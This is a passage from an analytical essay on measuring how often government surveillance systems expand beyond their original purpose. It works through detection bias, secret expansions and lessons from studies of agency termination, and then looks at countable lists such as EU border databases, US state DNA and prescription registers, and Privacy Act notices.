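Examining the same cases more closely doesn't help. Collier and Mahoney argue that close study of extreme cases tends to find an elaborate combination of unusual causes. These may correctly explain those cases, but it is a mistake to assume that they matter as much in ordinary ones.

### The arithmetic of detection

In practice the published record contains a few narrow systems as well. How far it misleads depends on two *detection probabilities*, where a detection probability is the chance that a system's history enters the published record. Let *p* be the true share of systems that expanded, *d*₁ the detection probability for an expanded system, and *d*₀ the detection probability for one that stayed narrow. Then

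share of expansions in the record = *p·d*₁ / (*p·d*₁ + (1 − *p*)·*d*₀)

The numerator is the share of all systems that expanded and left a record, and the denominator is the share that left a record, whether or not they expanded.

Suppose 20 of 100 surveillance systems expanded their purpose. If the probability that an expanded system is documented (*d*₁) is 0.8, 16 of those 20 are on record. If the probability for a system that did not expand (*d*₀) is 0.05, only 4 of the other 80 are. Then 80% of the 20 systems on record expanded, although the true share is 20% and the record of each system is accurate.

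The formula also fits Maria's kitchens, where every number is known. Twelve of the twenty households overspent and she heard of eight, so *d*₁ is 8/12. The other eight stayed on budget and she heard of one, so *d*₀ is 1/8. The formula gives 8/9, or 89%, which matches the share of overspenders among the stories she heard.

This table keeps the true share at 20% and changes the detection probabilities.

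| | *d*₀ = 0.20 | *d*₀ = 0.05 | *d*₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***d*₁ = 0.8** | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| ***d*₁ = 0.4** | 33% | 67% | 91% |
| ***d*₁ = 0.1** | 11% | 33% | 71% |

The apparent rate of expansion is very sensitive to the number people are least likely to think about, *d*₀, which is the probability that a system that kept its original purpose gets documented. Reducing *d*₀ from 0.05 to 0.01 removes three or four of these systems from the record and raises the apparent rate from 80% to 95%.

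Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. In the example, the true odds of expansion are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. An expanded system is 16 times as likely to be on record as a narrow one, so the odds in the record are 16 to 4, or 4 to 1. Dividing the odds in the record by the ratio gives the true odds. If 80% of documented systems expanded, the true share is 20% if the ratio is 16, 50% if it is 4, and about 4% if it is 100. So unless someone can estimate the ratio, an 80% share in the record is compatible with almost any true share.

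### Why expansions leave more documents

It is fairly obvious that *d*₁ is usually higher than *d*₀, but the reasons affect how much higher.

Newspapers report changes, so they cover police starting to search toll records but not toll cameras continuing to bill drivers. People have less reason to sue over a system that does what its founding law describes, though some sue over the original purpose. Campaign groups collect examples that help their campaigns, and official inquiries tend to follow scandals.

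Scholarly vocabulary also skews the record, because the term "function creep", which Koops found in wide use, has no counterpart for systems that kept to their purpose. A researcher who searches a library catalogue for the history of surveillance systems will therefore find those that expanded much more easily than those that did not.

Even careful professionals can make this mistake. Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler describe doctors who treat back pain and find a bulging or herniated disc in about two-thirds of the patients they send for a scan. The disc appears to cause the pain, but a 1994 study found such discs in about two-thirds of people without back pain. Back doctors seldom scan healthy backs, so they rarely see such cases. Privacy lawyers are in much the same position, because people don't hire them when a vehicle register is working normally.

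Several sources that are each somewhat more likely to cover expanded systems can together produce a large difference in documentation. An expanded system might have a 50% chance of press coverage, a 30% chance of attention from campaigners, a 30% chance of a lawsuit and a 20% chance of an academic study. If these are independent, the chance that none of these sources covers it is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 20%, so *d*₁ is about 0.8. For a narrow system the chances might be 1%, 1%, 0% and 3%, which makes *d*₀ about 0.05. The figures are invented, and in reality the sources are not independent, since campaigners and academics read newspapers. If the other three only picked up cases that the press had already covered, *d*₁ would be 0.5.

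Some sources record systems that stayed narrow. Auditors publish routine reports, governments publish annual statistics, and defenders of new schemes look for examples of restraint, as Scott Alexander did with prescription drugs. Failed proposals to expand a system also leave documents, as when two Swedish inquiries in the 1980s refused to widen preventive surveillance. These sources raise *d*₀, and a researcher who wants a balanced record should look at them first.

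Readers' judgment adds a further distortion, because people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. In one of their experiments, published in 1973, they read out lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. When asked which sex had appeared more often, 80 of 99 listeners picked the one with the famous names, which was the smaller group.

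The Social Security number and the phone records programme are famous examples of surveillance. If a reader is three times as likely to remember an expansion as a narrow system, the odds of expansion triple again, from 4 to 1 in the example's record to 12 to 1 in the reader's memory. Expansions would then make up 92% of the systems the reader remembers. Collier and Mahoney quote Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal's complaint about the hundreds of pages George and Smoke devote to failed deterrence: "The cumulative impression is overwhelming, and the mind tends to succumb."

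### Selection measured in news data

The closest measurements of this kind of selection come from studies of protests and war, where researchers sometimes have a second source that doesn't depend on journalists.

McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, in *Images of protest* (1996), compared police records of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* and on three national television networks. The media covered only a small fraction of the demonstrations. Large demonstrations, and those on subjects already in the news, were most likely to be covered.

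Uneventful registers probably get even less coverage than small demonstrations, since a demonstration happens on a particular day. The finding about subjects already in the news probably applies here too. After the 2013 leaks about American intelligence agencies, editors were presumably more willing to run a story about a minor change to an unrelated database. If so, *d*₁ rose that year, and a graph of reported expansions would go up even if the number of expansions did not.

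*A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann, 2016) examines a subtler problem, in which the suspected cause of violence also affects whether violence is reported. Some researchers had linked mobile phone coverage to more violence. But phones also make it easier for news of an attack to reach a journalist, so reported violence could rise with coverage even if actual violence did not. Weidmann compared media reports of attacks with military reports to distinguish more violence from more reporting.

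Expanded uses of surveillance are easier to document now than they once were. Digital systems keep logs of who searched for what, governments put their regulations online, and many countries have passed freedom of information laws. An unauthorised search of a paper file in 1960 may have left no trace, while the same search today can end up in an auditor's report. Part of any apparent increase in function creep since then may therefore come from better records. It is hard to say how much, because computers also made it much easier to expand a system's purpose.

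### Secret expansions

Officials sometimes hide expansions, which biases the record the other way. Some have stayed hidden for a very long time.

The US National Security Agency began its phone records programme in October 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the agency was building a database of Americans' calls, but two of the phone companies it named denied taking part, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm their role. That same month a secret court approved the collection under the Patriot Act. The government confirmed the programme only in June 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders. A coder who relied on published documents would have found no expansion in 2005 and a disputed newspaper story in 2010. The programme became public four and a half years or almost twelve years after it began, depending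 on which disclosure counts.

Another case took almost 64 years to come to light. The US Census Bureau had promised to keep people's answers confidential, but a 1942 wartime law let it share them with other agencies. In August 1943 it gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The law was public, but this use of it stayed secret until the historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer published the evidence in 2007.

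The US Drug Enforcement Administration started collecting records of Americans' international phone calls in bulk in 1992. The Justice Department admitted this in January 2015, in a court filing in the case of a defendant accused of breaking the trade embargo on Iran. Investigators had therefore used a drug database for another purpose. Both the system and its expansion had been secret, so even a seemingly complete public list of surveillance systems would have omitted the system.

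The known delays between secret expansions and their disclosure are a biased sample because they exclude expansions that are still secret, so their average is too short. Suppose each secret expansion has a 5% chance of coming to light in any year. After five years 77% of them would still be secret, and after thirteen years about half. A study of recent systems will therefore find too few expansions and could easily conclude that governments have become more restrained.

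Officials also have some choice over whether to admit an expansion. In *Strategic Reporting*, Gibilisco and Steinberg model a related decision in war, where a government can acknowledge that it killed civilians even though this may reduce its public support. In their model, the decision depends partly on whether an independent organisation might investigate. If governments treat surveillance the same way, a country with energetic journalists and watchdogs will admit more expansions, and would look worse than a country with the same number of expansions and nobody investigating.

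### Correcting a count for secrecy

Suppose a list contains all 100 systems of a kind, was drawn up without regard to what became of them, and includes 16 that are known to have expanded. Then *d*₀ no longer matters, because uneventful systems are on the list whether or not anyone wrote about them, but the detection probability *d*₁ still does. If only half of all expansions become known, the true rate is 16 / 0.5 = 32%. If a quarter do, it is 64%. *d*₁ cannot be below 16%, since more than 100 systems would then have expanded.

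The assumption that half of expansions are documented is a guess, and the share probably differs by kind of expansion. Legislatures publish new laws, so a coder who looks will find nearly all the expansions that came through legislation. Reinterpretations of an old law are much easier to hide, so a count is more likely to miss them. Suppose 12 of the 16 known expansions came from new laws and 4 did not. If only a quarter of the second kind surface, there were 16 of them, which makes 28 expansions in total and raises the overall rate from 16% to 28%. The strict rate counts only major expansions without a new law, the kind that worries critics most. It rises from 4% to 16% if all 16 were major.

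False alarms push the other way. Campaigners may report a use that was only planned, or journalists may misunderstand a technical link between databases. If half of real expansions surface, and 5% of narrow systems wrongly acquire a reputation for having expanded, then for *E* true expansions

16 = 0.5 × *E* + 0.05 × (100 − *E*)

which gives *E* ≈ 24. Even a small rate of false alarms takes the estimate down from 32% to 24%, because there are so many narrow systems for people to be wrong about.

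### Which way the record errs

Neither bias cancels the other automatically, and the net direction depends mostly on what the count of expansions is divided by.

Critics who work from published cases in effect divide known expansions by documented systems. Their figure is too high whenever *d*₁ is greater than *d*₀, even if most expansions stay secret. In the first example, suppose secrecy cuts *d*₁ from 0.8 to 0.4. The record then holds 8 expanded systems and 4 narrow ones, which gives a rate of 67%, still more than three times the true 20%. The record would understate the rate here only if fewer than one in twenty expanded systems were documented.

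Vehicle registers and benefit records seem unlikely to be documented less often when they expand, but this is more plausible for intelligence programmes, because officials may describe a programme's limited purpose in public and classify everything that happens to it later. If the chance of being documented is 0.1 for systems that expanded (*d*₁) and 0.2 for those that didn't (*d*₀), and half of all systems expanded, only a third of the documented ones will show an expansion. Critics often cite the Social Security number and the phone records programme together, but use of the number spread through published laws and orders, while the phone records programme stayed secret for years. Records of the two kinds of system may be wrong in opposite directions, so correcting both in the same way would be a mistake.

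Dividing the number of known expansions by the number of systems on a complete list usually underestimates how often systems expand, unless false reports of expansion outnumber undiscovered expansions. Lists may also omit secret systems or those abolished before anyone compiled the list. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman used a sample with this kind of bias when he studied whether government agencies ever die.

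Both detection probabilities can be estimated, though *d*₁ is harder. To estimate *d*₀, a researcher could draw 100 narrow systems at random from a complete list and check how many have a published history, which might take a few weeks. Estimating *d*₁ requires a second source that doesn't depend on the first, such as auditors' files or a large release of old archives. The overlap between the expansions listed in each source gives a rough idea of how many are missing from both.

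## A comparable case: whether government agencies ever die

Political scientists have tested the popular belief that government agencies live forever by using a complete list of agencies instead of remembered examples. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman 1976) begins with the common opinion that they "hardly ever die". Scholars held versions of this belief too. Theodore Lowi wrote that an agency's resources help it survive, and that its chances improve the longer it lasts. Supporting examples were easy to find, such as the US Geological Survey, which dates from 1879, and the Postal Service, which dates from 1789.

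### Kaufman's two snapshots

Kaufman compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that 27 had disappeared. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) divides this by 421, which gives 6%. Other scholars report that about 15% of the 1923 agencies had disappeared by 1973, which implies a starting group of about 180. The other 240 or so in Lewis's denominator are apparently agencies founded after 1923 that still existed in 1973. They should be excluded because Kaufman knew of them only from the 1973 list, so none of them could have disappeared by then. The better figure is 15% over fifty years, or about 0.3% a year.

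Even that figure is too low for agencies in general, because an agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 would be on neither of Kaufman's lists. Suppose a government founds ten agencies a year for fifty years and closes 4% of its agencies each year. At the end, about 220 of the 500 are left. A researcher who has only the first and last lists would see those 220 new agencies and miss the roughly 280 that closed.

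The agencies of 1923 were already survivors, since any that had failed earlier were no longer there to count. Kaufman also left out independent agencies, and Lewis cites earlier work suggesting that agencies inside cabinet departments last longer than those outside.

Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased, but *Reason* magazine's review said simply that he had answered yes to the question in his title.

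### Lewis's list

Lewis needed a source that recorded dead agencies, so he used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of the federal government, whose appendix lists every agency terminated since 1933. He took terminated agencies from the appendix and existing ones from the index of the 1996–97 edition. He left out advisory bodies, agencies run jointly with other countries, and educational and research institutions.

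The resulting list had 426 agencies that the government created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 of them had ended by the close of 1997. That is 59%, although Lewis's article, including its abstract, gives 62%. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a short summary of the article, gives the correct figure.

The percentage mixes agencies that had half a century to die with others that had a year or two. A yearly death rate avoids this. Lewis counted each agency once for every calendar year it existed, so the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995, contributes 23 agency-years. All the agencies together contribute 6,550 agency-years, and dividing the 251 deaths by that total gives a rate of about 3.8% a year. If that rate held at every age, half of all new agencies would be gone within about 18 years.

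Lewis's rate is roughly twelve times Kaufman's. The short-lived agencies missing from Kaufman's count explain part of the gap, but Lewis also covered a later period, included agencies outside the departments and may have used a looser definition of agency death.

### Who closes agencies, and when

Because Lewis had dates for every agency, he could also examine why they ended. He expected politicians to close agencies that their opponents had founded, and the data supported this. In a given year, an agency was about 67% more likely to end if the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was founded. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled the presidency and Congress as when government was divided. It was highest for agencies founded while one party controlled both and later exposed to full control by the other party, a change that Lewis estimates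 raised the risk by 236%.

Politicians seem to behave similarly in Britain. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James and colleagues, 2015) studied British executive agencies, which run services on behalf of government departments, from 1989 to 2012. Ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close, and the replacements for closed agencies performed no better. If closures were concentrated among agencies in the news, a researcher who found agencies by reading newspapers would overestimate how often British agencies close.

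An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age, though researchers disagree about how. The traditional view was that the risk is highest at birth and falls as the agency gains friends. Theories of how politicians protect the agencies they create imply that it rises, because the founding coalition is strongest at the start and later breaks up. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) proposes that the risk rises and then falls. Politicians learn how good an agency is mainly from occasional scandals and failures, and they wait for this evidence because closing an agency is expensive and hard to undo. The risk later falls because an agency that survives this period has probably shown that it is tolerable.

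They tested the idea on a corrected version of Lewis's data that excluded temporary agencies, in which 227 of 398 agencies (57%) had ended. The risk of ending fell at later ages, but the evidence that it first rose is weaker. In their most flexible model, the difference between the first and fifth years is significant only at about the 10% level. The peak is given as five years in the abstract but twelve in the conclusion, so its timing is also uncertain.

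If the risk of expansion also varies with age, data on a surveillance system's first three years would be a poor guide to its first thirty. But the risk may change with age for different reasons in agencies and registers. A register could become more tempting to other officials as it fills with data, and the agency studies provide no evidence about that.

### What counts as a death

The most important problem with Lewis's study is that the government rarely gives up a function when it closes an agency. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. The National Biological Service lost its independence that year, but most of its staff and functions moved to the Geological Survey.

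Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government had eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed. He did not count a simple change of name or the transfer of an entire agency into a larger one. He defended counting some reorganisations as deaths by arguing that an agency's place in government determines which politicians can influence it.

In *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability* (2020), Libgober considers the definition of agency death the main obstacle to settling the dispute between Kaufman and Lewis. He quotes Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2018), who compare the field to an autopsy at which doctors disagree about the cause of death and one "claims the patient has not died at all".

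Libgober tracked the staff instead, since a person is either on the federal payroll or not. Using 200 million employment records from 1974 to 2016, he studied agencies that Congress had abolished after they were widely seen to have failed. Abolition usually made their employees no more likely to leave government, and it did not lower their salaries. When critics attacked the Commodity Exchange Authority, which regulated trading in futures contracts, Congress replaced it in 1974 with a new commission and moved the staff there. In a rare exception, the Renegotiation Board, which recovered excess profits from defence contractors, ran out of funding in 1979 and its staff were disbanded.

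van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, used a stricter test than Lewis for when a reorganised agency becomes a new one. They required a new name, structure and leadership as well as different tasks. Lewis treats the National Archives and Records Service of 1949 as a new agency, because it had a new name, a new place in government and extra duties. They treat it as the old National Archives, because it kept the same head, building and staff. Their list has 142 independent agencies between 1935 and 2011, of which 74 ended.

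| Study | Agencies | Ended | Share | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman, 1923–1973 | about 180 alive in 1923 | 27 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Lewis, 1946–1997 | 426 | 251 | 59% | 3.8% |
| Carpenter and Lewis, same period | 398 | 227 | 57% | 3.6% |
| van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, 1935–2011 | 142 | 74 | 52% | 1.5% |

The yearly rates in the table come from dividing the published counts. The stricter definition probably explains some of the difference between 3.8% and 1.5%, but the lists also cover different kinds of agency. Twenty of the 142 agencies had already survived until the records began, which lowers the rate for the same reason as in Kaufman's study.

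Some researchers now distinguish between the ways an agency can end. *Termination, aggregation, or replacement?* (Yesilkagit, 2021) treats the three events in its title as competing outcomes, so an agency absorbed by another is counted separately from one that vanished. This distinction allows for American agencies to die often while their functions seldom do, in which case Kaufman and Lewis could both be roughly right about different things.

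### Lessons for surveillance systems

A list of surveillance systems should include those that no longer exist, and a researcher should follow each one year by year. Comparing the systems of 1990 with those of 2020 would repeat Kaufman's mistake. The error could go either way. Short-lived systems have less time to expand, so leaving them out could make expansion look too common. But expansion can also provoke politicians into closing a system, and then a list of survivors would make expansion look too rare.

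Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans wanted to abolish the Office of Technology Assessment because it had moved into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. They abolished it in 1995, after winning control of Congress. Suppose 30 of 100 surveillance systems expand, and governments later abolish half of those 30 but only a tenth of the other 70. That leaves 15 expanded systems and 63 narrow ones, so a list of surviving systems gives an expansion rate of 19% instead of 30%.

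When a new system replaces an old one, coders again face the question, raised by the Swedish law of 2007, of what counts as one system. For example, a government might close a register of fishing boats, set up to enforce catch limits, and pass its data and staff to a new coastal register that is also used to look for smugglers. The codebook defines a system by its organisation and method, but that may not settle this case, because the organisation is new and its staff are not. A coder should therefore record where a closed system's data and staff went, and report the expansion rate with the two registers counted as one system and as two.

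Van Witteloostuijn and colleagues also coded changes of purpose. They read each agency's entry in every edition of the *Manual* since 1935 and counted the purposes added to or removed from its mission statement. Researchers could do the same for any register with a regularly updated public description. Two coders agreed on 94.8% of 12,800 entries in a sample of 20 agencies, a figure not corrected for chance agreement.

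### Where the parallel fails

The documentation bias for surveillance systems probably runs in the opposite direction from the bias for agencies. People overestimated how long agencies last because survivors stay in view. Lewis suggests that old agencies seem especially durable partly because hardly anyone remembers the ones that died, such as the US Shipping Board and the Grain Futures Administration. Surveillance systems, however, attract attention when they expand. A complete list made agency deaths look more common than people had believed, but one of surveillance systems would probably make expansion look less common, unless secret expansions are very numerous. The agency case is evidence that casual impressions can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show whether critics of surveillance overestimate the rate of expansion, or by how much.

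An agency can also end only once, so Lewis could stop following it at that point. A register can add a purpose, lose it in court and add two more. A researcher coding surveillance systems therefore has to keep following each one after its first expansion, or later and possibly worse expansions will be missing from the data.

Agency deaths are also easier to find than changes in a surveillance system's purpose. Closing an agency usually takes a statute or an order, and the *Manual*'s editors add the agency to a published appendix, whereas a police force may reinterpret its powers without telling anyone. Lewis also excluded programmes and offices too small to appear in the *Manual*, and many surveillance systems are a single database in an office of that size.

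## Lists of surveillance systems complete enough to count

Lewis could count terminated agencies because the *United States Government Manual* listed them. No government appears to publish a similar list of its surveillance systems that includes the ones it has closed. For some kinds of system, a researcher can still make a complete list, because a law or an official register names them all. Hardly anyone has published a count of expansions for any of these kinds, so most of this section discusses what such a count would find and where it would be wrong.

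### The EU's six central databases

One agency, eu-LISA, runs or is building all six of the European Union's large databases for borders, asylum and policing, so the list does not depend on which ones made the news.

The Schengen Information System (SIS) holds alerts on wanted people, stolen goods and foreigners whom a member state wants to keep out. Eurodac stores asylum seekers' fingerprints, and the Visa Information System (VIS) stores visa applications. The Entry/Exit System (EES) records the arrival and departure of short-stay visitors from outside the Union. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen travellers who don't need a visa. ECRIS-TCN, an addition to the Union's exchange of criminal records, will show which member states have convicted a particular non-EU national. The table follows the regulations that govern each system.

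| System | In use since | Stated purpose | First expansion in law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | March 1995 | Share alerts, for public security and the control of movement | 2004–2005: new users, including the EU police agency Europol | In use; rebuilt in 2013 and 2023 with more kinds of data |
| Eurodac | January 2003 | Decide which state must handle an asylum claim | 2013: police and Europol may search it | In use; a 2024 law widens it again from June 2026 |
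| VIS | October 2011 | Support the common visa policy | 2019: shared identity store | In use; a 2021 law adds long-stay visas and residence permits |
| EES | October 2025 | Record entries and exits and find people who overstay | 2019: shared identity store | At all borders since April 2026 |
| ETIAS | Not in use | Check visa-free travellers for security, migration and health risks | 2019: shared identity store | No start date |
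| ECRIS-TCN | Not in use when the EES opened | Find which states hold a foreigner's convictions | 2019: shared identity store | Law in force since 2019 |

All six have expanded, at least on paper. For four of them, the first expansion came from the same two regulations, which the Union passed in May 2019. The regulations create a common store of names, passport details, fingerprints and facial images drawn from every database except SIS. Where national law allows it, police can search the store to identify someone they have stopped, which gives each database an extra purpose. EU documents call this linking merely technical, as Šarf noted. Under the codebook's rule for merged databases, the four rows share an event number, so the table contains six expanded systems but only three separate episodes of lawmaking.

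Lawmakers expanded three of the four systems before officials had entered any travellers. They adopted the EES regulation in 2017 and first expanded it in 2019, but the system only began operating in 2025. If we count expansions once they are authorised, all six systems have expanded. If we count them only once they are used, the figure is much lower. Officials have certainly used an expansion of SIS and one of Eurodac, but they cannot have used one of ETIAS.

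The count drops to one if it includes only databases built for another purpose and later opened to police, the expansion critics usually worry about most. The 2000 Eurodac regulation allowed officials to compare fingerprints only to apply the rules on which state handles an asylum claim. From July 2015, the 2013 law let police search the same fingerprints when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes, provided they had first tried certain other databases. The 2024 law lowered the minimum age for taking fingerprints from fourteen to six and added facial images.

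Eurodac is the only one of the six databases that had to be changed to give police access, because the other five provided for it from the start. SIS was partly a police system from the beginning, and ECRIS-TCN was intended for criminal justice bodies. The founding regulations of the EES and ETIAS each contain a chapter on police access. In 2008, three years before the VIS opened, the Council adopted a decision on police access alongside the main regulation. By then governments had learned to ask for police access at the start. A count of later expansions therefore makes the newer databases seem less prone to expansion than Eurodac.

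The VIS result also depends on which document the coder takes the purpose from. A short Council decision set up the system in 2004 and described it as a way for member states to exchange visa data. If that decision is the baseline, the police access of 2008 is an expansion and the count rises to two out of six. The codebook requires coders to copy the purpose from the law that set up the system, so the 2004 decision is probably the better choice, though the 2008 regulation was the first to set out the purpose in detail.

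A planned system can also shrink or stall. The EU first meant to open ETIAS in 2021 and more recently in the last quarter of 2026, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН's *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS* (2026) ("The EU still has no launch date for its paid entry system ETIAS"). The launch now has no date, as Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026) also reported. УНІАН adds that airport queues in the summer of 2026 led the EU to let countries suspend fingerprinting for the EES at their busiest crossings until early September, which a coder would record as a temporary narrowing.

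No study appears to have published a count for these six databases. The count is easy to check because the regulations are public, but six cases are too few to support much on their own. All six came from one set of institutions, which amended several of them in the same week.

### Programmes that nearly every American state runs

The fifty US states provide a longer list. Every state has a DNA database of offenders and now also has a law setting up a prescription-drug monitoring programme, the kind of pharmacy database that Scott Alexander cited as a model of restraint.

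Virginia created the first state DNA database in 1989 for people convicted of sex offences and violent crimes. A year later Virginia extended it to everyone convicted of a felony (a serious crime), and from 2003 the state also took samples from people arrested for violent felonies. Other states expanded their databases in much the same way. The best-known count is in *Maryland v. King* (2013), the US Supreme Court decision that upheld Maryland's sampling of people arrested for serious crimes. The court noted that all fifty states collected DNA from convicted felons, and that 28 states and the federal government collected it from some or all arrestees.

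That gives 56% of states by June 2013, but this is only a rough count of expansions. It may be too high because the court's 28 would include a state whose first database law already covered arrests, even though that state did not expand its database to include them. It may also be too low because a count of current laws can leave out a state that widened its database and later lost in court, which the codebook still counts as an expansion. Minnesota's appeals court struck down a rule of this kind in 2006, and Vermont's supreme court did so in 2014.

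The court's figures cover one point in time, so they don't show when each state acted. Researchers have compiled those dates for other purposes. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, used the timing of states' database expansions to estimate whether larger databases reduce crime. A coder studying purposes would have to go back further, to each state's first statute, to see how narrow it was.

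The prescription databases are a more awkward case because in some states they expanded from policing towards medicine, the reverse of what most critics of surveillance have in mind. California's, which dates from 1939 and is the oldest still running, began as a tool for narcotics officers. Doctors became important users much later, when states wanted them to spot patients collecting opioids from several clinics at once.

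States have also widened the range of drugs they record. Early programmes often covered only the most tightly controlled medicines, and many later added less tightly controlled ones. In December 2016 Ohio began to require reports on gabapentin, a nerve-pain drug that was not legally a controlled substance. In 2024 Louisiana added mifepristone and misoprostol, two drugs used in abortions, to its list of controlled substances. The state's database covers everything on that list, so it began to record both drugs without any amendment to its own law. A coder who compared only versions of that law would miss the change.

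These examples weaken Alexander's argument, because the databases have taken in new drugs and new users in state after state.

There appears to be no published count of how many states have widened their prescription monitoring programmes, or when they did so. Researchers could make one from the Prescription Drug Abuse Policy System, a legal dataset from Temple University researchers that codes state drug laws by date, including the rules on prescription databases. They should check a sample of it against the statutes. When the law professor Jill Horwitz and colleagues compared sources on prescription monitoring in 2018, they found that the sources often disagreed even about when a state's programme had begun, which also makes it hard to date the first expansion.

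Missouri did not authorize a statewide prescription drug monitoring program until 2021, mainly because some of its legislators objected on privacy grounds. Its law forbids using the records to stop someone from owning a gun and restricts what officials can pass to the police. So late systems don't always start with broad purposes, although the later EU databases did. Opponents who have watched other states may get limits written into the first law.

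### Why fifty states are not fifty cases

States copy one another and face the same outside pressures, so they are not separate trials.

When two states pass nearly the same law after hearing from the same campaigners, and with money from the same grant, the second law is only slightly more evidence about how databases change. For example, after Katie Sepich was murdered in New Mexico in 2003, her parents campaigned for DNA sampling at arrest. New Mexico passed "Katie's Law" in 2006, and the family took the campaign to other states. Congress later passed the Katie Sepich Enhanced DNA Collection Act, which offers states grants to help start collecting DNA from arrestees. Federal grants have also supported prescription databases since 2002.

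Statisticians have a formula for this. If any two of *n* cases have outcomes with a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that one state's choice tells you nothing about another's and 1 means that they always match, the cases carry about as much information as

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)·ρ)

With a correlation of only 0.1, the 50 states are equivalent to about eight and a half independent ones (50 / 5.9). For predicting what a similar programme would do elsewhere, the 56% figure therefore has a 95% range of roughly 23% to 89%, compared with roughly 42% to 70% if all 50 states were independent. The value of 0.1 is a guess, but even a weak tendency for states to copy each other removes most of the apparent precision.

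In June 2013, 22 states had no law like Maryland's, although the same campaigners and federal money were available to them. This suggests that expansion depends on local politics as well as on the technology. Comparing DNA databases with prescription databases would not reveal the effect of local politics.

Choosing programmes that exist in every state introduces another bias, because legislators liked those programmes and are probably more willing to extend programmes they like. A register that three states tried and dropped would not appear on this kind of list, much as short-lived agencies were missing from Kaufman's two snapshots. Someone could correct for this by searching old state statutes for databases that failed to spread, but this would be slow.

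### Privacy Act notices

The United States comes closest to having a public directory of government records about individuals. Under the Privacy Act of 1974, a *system of records* is a group of records that a federal agency controls and can search by a person's name or another identifier. *The Privacy Act of 1974* (Stuessy, 2023), an overview for Congress, describes the process for creating such a system or significantly changing one. The agency submits a proposal to Congress and to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House body that oversees agencies' spending and rules. After any comments from OMB, the agency publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

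The Privacy Act normally forbids an agency to disclose someone's records without their written consent. It has a dozen or so exceptions, and the most important one here is the *routine use*. Despite its name, a routine use is the disclosure of a record outside the agency for a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected it (Barnes and Bernstein, 2026, *The "Routine Use" Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974*). The Act doesn't define "compatible", so the agency, OMB and the courts have to interpret it.

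To add a routine use, an agency publishes a new or revised notice stating who will receive the records and why. It also reports the change to OMB and to the relevant committees of Congress. It must then wait 30 days for public comments. It has to consider them, but it doesn't have to answer them or explain why it rejected them. It also doesn't have to write to the people whose records it already holds.

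This procedure is very convenient for a coder because each new routine use is a dated, public record of a new user or purpose. Barnes and Bernstein sort routine uses into three groups. Some are essential to the programme, as when an agency sends employees' details to a payroll contractor. Others protect the programme, as when Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, passes records to the Justice Department to prosecute fraud. The rest come from other laws, as when the tax authority sends income data to the health department to check whether a child qualifies for subsidised insurance. Sharing data with a payroll contractor would rarely be a major expansion, but sharing tax data with the health department might be, and it is based on a statute.

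Two sources make counting possible. The first is *Privacy Act Issuances*, which holds compilations of the notices from 1995 onwards on GovInfo, the government's online archive. The *Federal Register*'s office compiles them every two years, and anyone can download them in bulk as structured text, with a separate file for each agency in each edition. The second is a search dashboard built by 18F, a government technology team that has since closed, and the Federal Privacy Council, a group of federal privacy officials. It splits *Federal Register* notices going back to 1994 into sections, so users can search the routine uses alone and download the results as a spreadsheet. It works best on notices that follow templates OMB issued in 2016. To find notices it failed to split, users have to search the full text, and some notices from before 2000 exist only as plain text.

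The dashboard is handy for looking things up, but the archive is better for counting, because its successive editions show the same system at different times. A study could run like this:

1. Take the 1995 edition, draw 200 systems at random and copy out each one's stated purpose and routine uses.
2. Find the same systems in every later edition, using their official numbers, and note mergers, renamings and deletions.
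3. List each routine use that appears for the first time, with the date of its notice.
4. Have two people code each addition as major or minor without knowing what the press wrote about the system.

Step 3 needs care because one instruction can produce many additions. In January 2017 OMB told agencies to make every notice allow disclosure to help respond to a data breach, and agencies across the government added nearly identical clauses. A program that only counted new paragraphs would show a large burst of expansion around that time, all from one memo about security. The rule on shared event numbers handles this.

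Step 2 will be hard where agencies have reorganised. When the Department of Homeland Security absorbed 22 agencies in 2003, their record systems moved with them, and many later got new names and numbers. A system that seems to have disappeared from one department may be running in another under a broader notice.

The archive also starts in 1995, when agencies had already been adding routine uses for twenty years, so some systems had expanded before its first edition. Those that did not expand again would appear never to have expanded. Older printed compilations could fill this gap for a small sample.

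### What the notices leave out

Much of the sharing that critics fear requires no public notice. An agency's employees can see its records if they need them for their work, and Barnes and Bernstein point out that the "agency" here is the whole department. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Drug Enforcement Administration both belong to the Justice Department, so one can use the other's records without a routine use, public notice or log. A study of routine uses would therefore miss any expansion that happens this way.

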